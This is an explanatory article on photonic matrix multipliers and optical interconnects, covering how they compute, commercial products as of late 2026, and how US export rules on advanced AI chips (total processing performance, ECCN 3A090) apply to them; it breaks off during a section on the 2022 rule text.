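# Photonic matrix multipliers and optical interconnects under AI chip export rules

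## What the export rules measure, and two kinds of optical chip

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), especially to China. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second with the number of bits in the values it multiplies.

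Nearly all AI chips on the market are electronic and use transistors to do arithmetic on binary digits. A few companies and laboratories build processors that do part of this arithmetic with light. The core of such a processor is a photonic matrix multiplier, which passes modulated light through an optical network and detects the result. The strength of the light varies continuously, so it is unclear which bit length to use in the TPP formula. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the device at all, since they currently refer to "digital processing units". Optical interconnects, which are more common, move data between chips without doing arithmetic and raise different legal questions.

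### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a vector is a single column of them. Multiplying a vector by a matrix means multiplying the entries in each row of the matrix by the matching entries of the vector, then adding up the products for that row. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector is (5, 7), the top row gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and the bottom row gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43, so the result is (19, 43).

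A processor can work this out by keeping a running total. For the top row it starts at zero, adds 1 × 5 to reach 5, then adds 2 × 7 to reach 19. Each step is a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), which is one multiplication followed by one addition. The usual notation is D = A × B + C, where C is the total so far and D is the new total. The example takes four MACs, two for each row.

Multiplying one matrix by another means repeating the procedure for each column of the second matrix. If that matrix has the columns (5, 7) and (6, 8), the column (6, 8) yields (22, 50), and the whole product takes eight MACs. By this method, multiplying a square matrix with n rows by a vector takes n² MACs, and multiplying it by another matrix of the same size takes n³. With a thousand rows, the vector takes a million MACs and the matrix a billion.

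Neural networks, the programs behind almost all current AI, consist mostly of this operation. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. It first computes weighted sums of the inputs, using weights learned in training, which amounts to multiplying the input vector by a matrix of weights. It then applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million MACs for each input vector but applies the simple function only 4,096 times.

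A language model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word) performs roughly one MAC per weight per token. With 70 billion weights, that is about 70 billion MACs per token, not counting the matrix multiplications that relate tokens to one another. A chip's MAC rate is therefore a fair first measure of its usefulness for AI, though memory and data links also limit its performance in practice.

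### Computing with light and carrying data as light

In a photonic matrix multiplier, modulators set a property of several light beams, such as their brightness, to represent the input vector. The beams pass through an optical network that weakens and combines them according to the weights in a matrix. Detectors then convert the light into electrical signals that represent the output vector. With the matrix from the example above and an input of (5, 7), the output should be close to (19, 43). The surrounding electronics include digital-to-analog converters (DACs) that drive the modulators, analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) that turn the detectors' signals back into binary numbers, and ordinary memory and control logic.

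An optical interconnect converts electrical bits into light, sends the light through a fibre or a waveguide (a channel for light on a chip), and converts it back into the same bits. Engineers use these links because electrical signals in copper fade faster and take more power to send as data rates and distances grow.

Lightmatter, a US company, has developed one product of each kind. Its Envise processor multiplies matrices optically. Its Passage interconnect is a layer of silicon with built-in waveguides that carry data between the processor chips mounted on it. People call both products photonic chips, but a graphics processor mounted on Passage still does every multiplication in its own transistors. Co-packaged optics, which are optical transmitters and receivers mounted in the same package as a processor or switch chip, also carry data without doing any of the multiplication.

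Envise performs MACs that count toward TPP, while Passage alone performs none and so has a TPP of zero. Interconnects matter to the export rules because the original chip controls also tested how fast a chip exchanged data with the outside. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The US government dropped that test from the main chip entry in 2023.

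### The Commerce Control List and what a licence requirement means

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of goods, software and technology, in particular those with both civilian and military uses. The regulations include the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

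The two entries that matter most here are ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced computing integrated circuits, and ECCN 4A090, which covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A stands for hardware. Related software and technology, such as chip designs, have separate entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created 3A090 and 4A090 in its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

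Some chips that meet the 3A090 parameters belong under a different entry because of another feature, such as encryption. To keep these chips under the same controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries. For example, a chip of this kind that belongs under the encryption entry 5A002 becomes a 5A002.z item.

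If an item is on the list, exporters must apply to BIS and obtain permission before shipping it to certain destinations or recipients, or for certain uses, unless the regulations provide an exception. The same requirement applies to reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. It also applies to some chips made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items that derive from US technology or software, or that come from plants relying on US equipment. A photonic processor made in a European or Asian factory can therefore fall under the rules.

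BIS announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. It normally grants them under a "presumption of approval" and normally refuses them under a "presumption of denial". Case-by-case review has no default outcome.

### Total processing performance

The formula and thresholds date from the October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. After companies complained that the 2022 controls were too complex, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations, though it rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the controls. The rewritten entry applies to integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units, whereas the 2022 text named photonic units among its examples.

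Technical notes attached to the entry define the number:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of MACs, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the convention of industry data sheets, which count each MAC as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length of the operation is the largest bit length of the inputs to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and accumulates the products in a 32-bit register, the bit length is 8.

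Suppose a data sheet advertises 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 300 trillion MACs per second, so MacTOPS is 300 and TPP is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. Multiplying the advertised 600 by 8 gives the same result. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second also has a TPP of 4,800. The formula includes bit length because many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Without it, a chip's score would depend on which format its maker chose to advertise.

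If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. For chips that can skip zeros in a matrix, a feature called sparsity, the score is based on their speed without it. Nvidia's H200, for instance, has an advertised peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to bring a chip under 3A090. A chip with a lower TPP can also be covered if its performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, which is the area in square millimetres of only those logic dies made with certain modern transistors. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine many smaller chips, each under the main threshold, into an equally powerful system. The entry has two paragraphs on processors, and a chip falls under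 one of them if it meets both conditions in any row below.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an applicable die area of 400 square millimetres has a performance density of 6.0, so it falls under 3A090.a. If the area is 800 square millimetres, the density is 3.0 and the chip falls under 3A090.b. If the area is 1,600 square millimetres, which would take at least two large dies, the density is 1.5 and neither paragraph covers the chip.

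A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both paragraphs if its maker neither designed it nor markets it for data centres, which exempts many consumer graphics cards. Another paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, and does not use TPP.

### The law in December 2026

The destinations that require a licence have changed several times, but TPP has remained the measure. The 2022 rule applied to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon extended it to Macau. In 2023 BIS widened the requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries of national security concern, countries of missile technology concern and countries under arms embargoes. China is in all three. Countries also in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain allies and partners, were exempt.

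In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding immediately, even though the agency is still collecting comments on it. In line with an executive order, the new text replaces "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", so chips under 3A090 appear as "advanced SI semiconductors".

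As of December 2026, an exporter of processors under 3A090, or of computers under 4A090, needs a licence in these cases, subject to the exceptions in the regulations:

- The destination is Macau or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The November rule restored this requirement as it stood before the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis.
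- The destination is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- The recipient, wherever it is, has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
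- The exporter knows that the items will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considers the destination when it reviews a licence application. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval for most others. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau, on several conditions, though they still need a licence.

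The data-centre control is the biggest change in the November rule. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train models on chips in a third country even if it could not have imported those chips. The government aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Operators already providing such access must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

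"Significant" here means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. That threshold equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explained that the control applies to processors under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and the related .z items. A photonic processor outside those entries would therefore also fall outside the data-centre control, however many an operator installed.

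Every later calculation depends on whether the November rule also changed the parameters or technical notes of 3A090. The rule does amend part 774 of the regulations, which contains the Control List. It deletes ECCN 4E091, the entry that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of AI models. It also narrows the ways that chip factories and packaging firms can overcome a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a. Those ways are in Note 1 to 3A090.a, as a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had described in April. Note 1 plays no part in the calculation of TPP.

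The 2023 TPP formula and thresholds very probably remain in force. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster in its list of the changes included a new threshold or definition of TPP, and both would probably have mentioned a revision that affected every large chip designer. The data-centre control also uses TPP as its unit, which would be odd if BIS had meant to replace the measure. However, an omission from two summaries is weaker evidence than the amended entry itself. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may revise it afterwards.

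## How light multiplies a matrix

A photonic processor has digital inputs and outputs but does the multiplication in analog. This affects both its TPP and whether it counts as containing a "digital processing unit".

### From digital numbers to light and back

The matrix from the earlier example has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input vector is (5, 7). The processor reads the 5 and the 7 from electronic memory as binary numbers, and a DAC turns each into a voltage. Each voltage drives a modulator, which controls how much of a laser beam passes through. One beam emerges with a power of 5 microwatts and the other with 7.

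In the simplest designs, the optical network stores each weight as a transmission, the fraction of the light that gets through an element. A passive element cannot pass more light than it receives, so the network stores the matrix divided by its largest entry, with 0.25 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.75 and 1 in the bottom row. Each input beam splits in half because both rows need both inputs. In the top row, 2.5 microwatts reach the 0.25 element and 3.5 microwatts reach the 0.5 element. One photodetector collects the light that gets through, 0.625 + 1.75 = 2.375 microwatts. The photodetector for the bottom row receives 1.875 + 3.5 = 5.375 microwatts.

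Each photodetector produces a current proportional to the light that hits it. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and an ADC rounds the voltage to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Multiplying the readings by 8 undoes the scaling and the splitting and gives (19, 43). Noise can change the answer. A reading of 2.40 microwatts at the first photodetector would give 19.2, which still rounds to 19, but a reading of 2.45 would give 19.6, which rounds to 20.

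| Stage | What happens | Form of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Supplies the inputs and weights | Digital |
| DAC | Turns binary numbers into voltages | Digital in, analog out |
| Modulator | Sets the brightness of each beam | Analog |
| Optical network | Scales each beam by a weight | Analog |
| Photodetector and amplifier | Add the beams and produce a voltage | Analog |
| ADC | Rounds the voltage to a binary number | Analog in, digital out |
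| Digital logic | Rescales the result and passes it on | Digital |

The weights also start as digital numbers. Electronics load them into the network by applying voltages or currents to its elements, usually much less often than the inputs change.

Brightness cannot be negative, but weights and inputs often are. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) models the usual remedy of giving each output two photodetectors and subtracting one reading from the other. For a weight of −0.5, the network sends 25% of the beam to the positive detector and 75% to the negative one. To allow negative inputs, the modulator rests at half transmission, and each input raises or lowers the transmission from there. A filter after the detectors removes the constant part of the signal.

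Modulators also respond unevenly to voltage. To keep the encoding error below 2%, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues used only transmissions between about 0.2 and 0.8, which left part of the range unused.

### Meshes of interferometers

The designs differ mainly in how the network holds the weights. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer mixes light from two waveguides in a splitter, slightly delays one of the two resulting beams and mixes them again. Light waves reinforce each other when they meet in step and cancel when they meet out of step, so the delay determines how much light leaves by each exit. A phase shifter, often a tiny heater, sets the delay.

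In the original form of this design, the numbers are amplitudes, the heights of the light waves, rather than powers. Power is the square of amplitude, and a delay of half a wavelength turns a positive amplitude into a negative one. Suppose an interferometer has two ideal 50:50 splitters, a phase shifter φ on its first input and a phase shifter θ between the splitters. It multiplies the two input amplitudes by this matrix:

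```
                   | e^(iφ) sin(θ/2)     cos(θ/2) |
T  =  i e^(iθ/2) × |                              |
                   | e^(iφ) cos(θ/2)    −sin(θ/2) |
```

The term e^(iφ) stands for a delay by the angle φ. The factor in front of the matrix delays both outputs equally, so we can ignore it here. If φ is zero and θ makes the sine 0.6 and the cosine 0.8, the inputs (5, 7) become 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6 and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 7 = −0.2. The total power is 25 + 49 = 74 before and 73.96 + 0.04 = 74 after. A matrix that preserves total power in this way is called unitary.

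A large enough mesh of interferometers can multiply by any unitary matrix, but the weight matrices of neural networks are almost never unitary. Designers therefore use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a product of three matrices, W = UΣV*. U and V* are unitary, and Σ only scales individual entries of the vector. The light passes through one mesh for V*, then a column of amplifiers or attenuators for Σ, then a second mesh for U, as *Efficient computation of the singular value decomposition with linear photonic circuits* (2026) describes.

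For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the two entries of Σ are about 5.46 and 0.37. A chip that can only attenuate would divide both by 5.46 and set its attenuators to 1 and 0.067, and the electronics would then multiply the result by 5.46. For N inputs, each of the two meshes needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers and the middle column needs N more, so the total is N², or 4,096 for a 64 × 64 matrix. A digital computer can calculate the settings, or engineers can tune the mesh layer by layer while measuring its output. *Programmable recirculating bricks mesh architecture for photonic neural networks* (2026) covers the layer-by-layer method.

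Reading the answer is harder than in the first example because a photodetector measures power, so it registers the same value for −0.2 as for 0.2. Recovering the sign requires a reference beam and more complex circuits. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues therefore studied a simpler kind of mesh that gives each input its own wavelength and represents numbers as power.

Loss limits the size of a mesh. In the modelled version of an N × N mesh, light crosses up to N + 1 interferometers in a row. With the model's figure of 0.23 decibels for each heater-tuned device, the light loses about 5% of its power at every crossing. On the longest path, about 3% remains after 65 crossings in a 64 × 64 mesh, and about 0.1% after 129 crossings in a 128 × 128 mesh. Small manufacturing errors also build up along the path.

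### Microrings and crossbars

A microring resonator is a loop of waveguide, typically tens of micrometres across, next to a straight one. It captures light whose wavelength fits around the loop a whole number of times. In a microring weight bank, each input has its own wavelength, and all the wavelengths travel together in one waveguide. A copy of this combined light goes to every row of the matrix, where one ring per wavelength applies the weights. Tuning a ring slightly towards or away from its wavelength changes how much of that input goes to the row's positive detector and how much to its negative one. Each detector responds to the total power it receives, which adds up the wavelengths without further circuitry.

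Rings are compact, which suits dense chips, but they are sensitive to temperature, as Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) noted in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. Their usable spectrum is also limited. A ring responds to a series of evenly spaced wavelengths, and all the inputs must fit into the gap between two of them. Modulating a beam faster spreads it over a wider band, and Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated that the gap must be at least 10 × N × the sampling rate.

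A typical gap of 1 terahertz leaves room for 100 inputs at 1 billion samples per second, but only 10 inputs at 10 billion. A square bank with the maximum number of inputs performs 10 trillion MACs per second at the slower rate and 1 trillion at the faster one, so raising the sample rate lowers the device's total throughput.

A photonic crossbar resembles the first example most closely. It splits each input evenly among all the output waveguides, and a tunable absorber on each path holds one weight. All the inputs can share a wavelength, so the available spectrum doesn't limit the size of the matrix, but the design wastes light. In an N × N crossbar, only 1/N of the light from each input goes towards a given output, and merging N beams into one waveguide reduces it by another factor of N. In a 100 × 100 crossbar, one ten-thousandth of the light from an input reaches a given detector, even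 with every absorber fully open.

Some crossbars hold their weights in phase-change materials, which switch between a more and a less transparent state. The materials keep their state without power, which saves energy while the weights are fixed. According to Liu and colleagues, these materials still switch slowly and wear out, so they suit tasks whose weights rarely change.

### Free space, and multiplication at the detector

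*An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes a multiplier in which light crosses open space, rather than waveguides, between flat arrays of pixels. The first array displays the input vector as a pattern of bright and dark pixels, with one copy for each row of the matrix. A second array, whose pixel transmissions match the weights, performs all the multiplications at once. Optics then gather the light from each row onto a single detector, which adds the products. Each product can contribute less than one photon on average, because only the total has to be large enough to measure.

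Diffractive networks also send light through space or through a chip. Finely patterned layers scatter the light so that it forms the desired product on the far side. The weights are built into the layers' shape, so the device uses very little power but is hard to reprogram. Liu and colleagues judged such networks most effective for specific image-processing tasks. The Chinese research chip ACCEL, for instance, places a diffractive stage in front of analog electronics.

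*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) proposed using photoelectric multiplication for neural networks. In this method, the inputs and the weights both arrive as light, so the optical network doesn't store the weights, and the multiplication happens at the detectors. A splitter combines beams with amplitudes a and b, and sends their sum to one detector and their difference to another. The detectors measure power, so they register (a + b)²/2 and (a − b)²/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2ab, twice the product.

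The top row of the example takes two time steps. In the first, the weight 1 meets the input 5, and the detectors register 18 and 8, a difference of 10. In the second, the weight 2 meets the input 7, and the detectors register 40.5 and 12.5, a difference of 28. Charge builds up over both steps to 38, twice the row's result of 19, and the ADC reads this charge only once, after the last step. The startup Opticore also uses time as one dimension of the matrix, according to Berkeley Science Review's *making light work of matrix multiplication* (2026). One of its founders, Ryan Hamerly, is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

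A "photonic" processor may do even less of its arithmetic in light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues described Lightmatter's 2025 processor as broadcasting its inputs optically but weighting and accumulating them electronically.

### What stays electronic, and what conversion costs

Light is hard to store, so photonic processors keep their data in electronic memory. Lightelligence, which makes photonic processors, told Physics World in *optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing* that it expected such hybrid designs to last at least the next few decades. Digital circuits also schedule the work, load the weights and correct for drift. The simple functions between the layers of a neural network usually run on electronics too, because light beams barely affect one another in ordinary materials. However, MIT researchers built a chip that performs all the key computations of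 a deep neural network with light, according to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*.

Every conversion between the two domains takes energy. *Green Light* (2026), which simulates photonic accelerators, lists a fast digital-to-analog converter at 50 milliwatts and a photodetector at 1.1 milliwatts. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) notes that converters dominate the power consumption of many analog processors.

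Larger arrays do more arithmetic per conversion, because an N × N array performs N² MACs in one pass but needs only N DACs and N ADCs. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that each converter uses about 15 femtojoules per level at a billion samples per second. At 8 bits (256 levels), one input and one output together need about 38 milliwatts, including 30 milliwatts for the amplifier.

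A 10 × 10 array would then perform 0.2 trillion operations per second (TOPS), counting each MAC as two operations, and its interface would draw 0.38 watts, which gives about 0.5 TOPS per watt. The figure rises to about 5 for a 100 × 100 array and about 50 for a 1,000 × 1,000 array. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on up to 700 watts, or about 2.8 TOPS per watt. A small photonic array is thus less efficient than a current graphics processor even when only the power for its converters and amplifiers is counted, and not the power for its light.

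The advantage does not keep growing with size, because the power used elsewhere grows faster than the power used by the interface. If a heater of 2 milliwatts holds each weight, a 100 × 100 array needs 20 watts to hold its matrix, and its efficiency falls below 1 TOPS per watt. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues found that laser power also grows, in proportion to N^1.5 for microrings and N^2.5 for crossbars, and that the loss in a mesh eventually makes it grow exponentially. Their best-case estimates for each design are below, alongside figures for two existing chips.

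| Design | Largest matrix | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Microring weight bank (simulated) | 100 × 100 | up to 15 |
| Crossbar (simulated) | 100 × 100 | up to 0.4 |
| Interferometer mesh (simulated) | 800 × 800 | up to 10 |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 128 × 128 | 0.81 |
| IBM's Hermes, an analog electronic chip | 256 × 256 | 9.76 |

The simulated figures are optimistic because they are based on ideal passive components and leave out digital memory and control logic, while the H200's 700 watts cover the whole module. The simulated systems also only had to match the accuracy of a digital system with 4-bit weights. The figure for meshes does not account for manufacturing errors or limits on chip size, and the largest mesh cited was a 64 × 64 device from Lightmatter.

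The efficiency of *LightMat-HP* (2026), a photonic-electronic system, rose from 1.23 billion floating-point operations per second per watt on 16 × 16 matrices to 39 billion on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, because the fixed power draw of the lasers, converters and control logic was spread over more work.

All this assumes that the weights stay in place while many input vectors pass through. Loading a new matrix means setting N² elements, so a processor that changed its weights for every vector would lose most of the benefit. A model with 70 billion weights would fill a 64 × 64 array about 17 million times, and a 2,048 × 2,048 array about 17,000 times. Photonic processors therefore work best when each block of weights is used for thousands of vectors before being replaced. That happens in prefill, when a language model processes the whole prompt, but much less afterward, when it generates its answer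 one token at a time.

### PACE, a machine for short loops

Lightelligence built the Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine (PACE) for a task that needs little memory and many fast repetitions. Yichen Shen led work at MIT on interferometer meshes for deep learning before founding the company, known in Chinese as Xizhi Technology, in 2017. Lightelligence released PACE in 2021 and published the details in *Nature* in April 2025, according to the company's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026).

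PACE multiplies a vector of 64 entries by a 64 × 64 matrix. According to Liu and colleagues, its photonic chip has more than 16,000 optical components and sits face to face with an electronic control chip made in a 28-nanometre process. Three of them have a stake in the machine because they are named on the *Nature* paper or run Lightelligence, the company behind it, but the paper's reviewers praised it for reporting measurements of the whole system instead of extrapolating from a small demonstration. Shen's earlier research used coherent meshes, which represent numbers as the amplitude of light. Lightelligence moved to an incoherent design that uses brightness, which it found easier to control precisely and less sensitive to noise.

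The published task was the Ising problem, which originated in the physics of magnets. The goal is to set many two-way switches, each of which affects the others, so that the total energy is as low as possible. Many logistics and scheduling problems can take this form. In a closely related problem, max-cut, the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If three points all link to one another, at most two of the three links can run between the groups.

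*Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes the loop that PACE runs. The chip encodes an input vector of ones and zeros as light and dark. The optical array multiplies this vector by the matrix, and the electronics convert the 64 results back to electrical signals and compare each with a programmable 8-bit threshold. Results above the threshold become ones in the next input vector, and results below it become zeros. The loop repeats until the values settle.

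A simplified version for max-cut shows why this works. In a list of ones and zeros, a one means that a point belongs to group A, and the matrix records which points are linked. Multiplying the matrix by the list gives the number of neighbours each point has in group A. If a point has four neighbours and three of them are in A, putting it in group B cuts three of its links, so the threshold for that point is two.

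Such a loop can get stuck on a mediocre answer. Random noise helps it escape, and *Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines*, an earlier study of the method, found that the algorithm performs better with some noise than with none. PACE therefore adjusts its laser power and amplifiers to add noise. To limit errors in the multiplication itself, it uses lookup tables to correct the number sent to each DAC and a cooler to steady the temperature. Liu and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 7.61 bits.

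The clock runs at up to 1 gigahertz, and one cycle of the loop takes 3 nanoseconds. Light crosses the multiplier in 150 picoseconds, according to Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, so the electronics account for about 95% of the delay. The cycle is still shorter than the 63 nanoseconds per step in the earlier study, which ran the same kind of algorithm on a reprogrammable electronic chip, though with 100 variables instead of 64.

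Reports differ on how much faster PACE is than graphics processors (GPUs), but a factor of about 100 is better supported than 500. Liu and colleagues reported computation times two orders of magnitude shorter. That fits an earlier company claim, reported in TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute*, that PACE was 117 times faster than Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming card. Dumé wrote that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* also gave a factor of 500, but compared PACE with small photonic circuits. Five nanoseconds is less than two cycles of the loop, so it is more likely the time for a single pass than for a finished solution.

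That factor compares delay on one small problem. A GPU reaches its full speed only on large batches of work, and a 64 × 64 matrix uses very little of its capacity. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how PACE would compare with a GPU on a language model.

### Commercial accelerators in late 2026

By December 2026, outside users could run programs on several photonic processors, mostly through pilots and evaluations. The largest performance figures are for products not yet on sale.

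Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, uses free-space optics. It has offered its first server, Iris Nova, for evaluation since April (Lumai, 2026). The server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time, using an optical engine for the core mathematics and a digital processor for control and software. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* lists matrices of up to 2,048 × 2,048 and a precision equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit integers. On the same page, Lumai advertises up to 100 TOPS per watt for its next servers, Aura and Tetra, but not for Iris Nova.

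Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* argues that larger systems are inherently more efficient, because throughput grows with the square of the vector size while power grows only in proportion to it. Converter power does grow in proportion to vector size, but laser power grows faster because each input has to be shared among more outputs.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, may provide independent evidence. It will install Iris servers in its Scaling Inference Lab and test them on real workloads, according to *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* (Photonics Online, November). Until then, the claim of 90% lower power consumption comes only from Lumai. The company recommends its servers for prefill and pairs them with ordinary chips for the rest of inference.

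Q.ANT, a German company, launched its second-generation processor in 2025. In June 2026, it ran a diffusion model for generating images and a recurrent neural network on that chip, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. Developers can use Q.ANT's hardware through a pilot with the hosting company IONOS.

On 17 November Q.ANT presented the Gen 2+, which computes Fourier transforms in a single optical pass, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies and amounts to multiplying the signal by a fixed matrix. In the demonstration, the chip worked alongside an AMD GPU and replaced an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems with both generations of chip in the second half of 2027.

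Lightelligence released a successor to PACE in March 2025. The company's *PACE® 2* describes a card with a 128 × 128 matrix, 8-bit output and more than 40,000 photonic devices. The card plugs into a standard server, and the company reports that it has shorter delays than commercial GPUs on certain algorithms. Lightelligence has not said how many cards it has sold.

In *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), Lightmatter presented its photonic processor as research for the future and said its commitment to customers was to connect chips.

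The most ambitious figures come from Neurophos, a Texas startup that raised $110 million in January 2026. The company expected to have hardware for customers to evaluate within the year and commercial systems in 2028, according to *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026). Peddie noted in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* that the company had not yet shipped a product. Its modulators use metamaterials, surfaces with structures smaller than the wavelength of light, and the company says they are about 10,000 times smaller than today's modulators. At that size, a 1,000 × 1,000 array would fit on about 25 square millimetres and run at 56 gigahertz, Tom's Hardware reported in *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors*.

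The company projects that its first chip will perform 470 quadrillion operations per second on 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to TechSpot. One array of that size and speed would perform 112 quadrillion, about a quarter of the projection, so the chip presumably contains several arrays or the company counts operations differently.

The projection is for 4-bit numbers, and one likely reason is the energy that conversion uses. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated that a fast ADC uses about 50 femtojoules per level at 10 billion samples per second. At that energy per level, the thousand ADCs of a single array running at 56 gigahertz would draw about 45 watts for 4-bit output and about 720 watts for 8-bit output. The real figures would be higher, because the energy per level rises with speed.

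## Whether an optical engine is a digital processing unit

In 2022, ECCN 3A090 expressly covered photonic processors if they were powerful enough. Since November 2023, its processor paragraphs have required a digital processing unit and no longer mention photonics. An optical chip shipped on its own therefore very probably falls outside the entry. A package that combines optics with digital electronics, like Lightelligence's PACE, is harder to classify.

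### Four paragraphs in 2022

The original 3A090 entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added in October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that also scored 4,800 or more under any of four paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Units counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | Digital processor units that execute machine instructions | Bit length × TOPS |
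| a.2 | Other digital "primitive computational units" | Bit length × TOPS |
| a.3 | Analog, multi-value or multi-level "primitive computational units" | 8 × TOPS |
| a.4 | Any combination of these | Sum of the scores |

Paragraph a.1 covered ordinary processors, which follow a program's instructions. Paragraph a.2 added digital circuits that do arithmetic without such instructions, for example a fixed grid of multipliers that data flows through.

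BIS defined a primitive computational unit as anything that received one or more inputs and produced one or more outputs, with or without adjustable weights. The inputs, weights and outputs could be analog signal levels or digital numbers. BIS counted 2N − 1 operations for a unit with N inputs. It gave ten examples of such units, including floating-point units, artificial neurons, analog multipliers and "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics".

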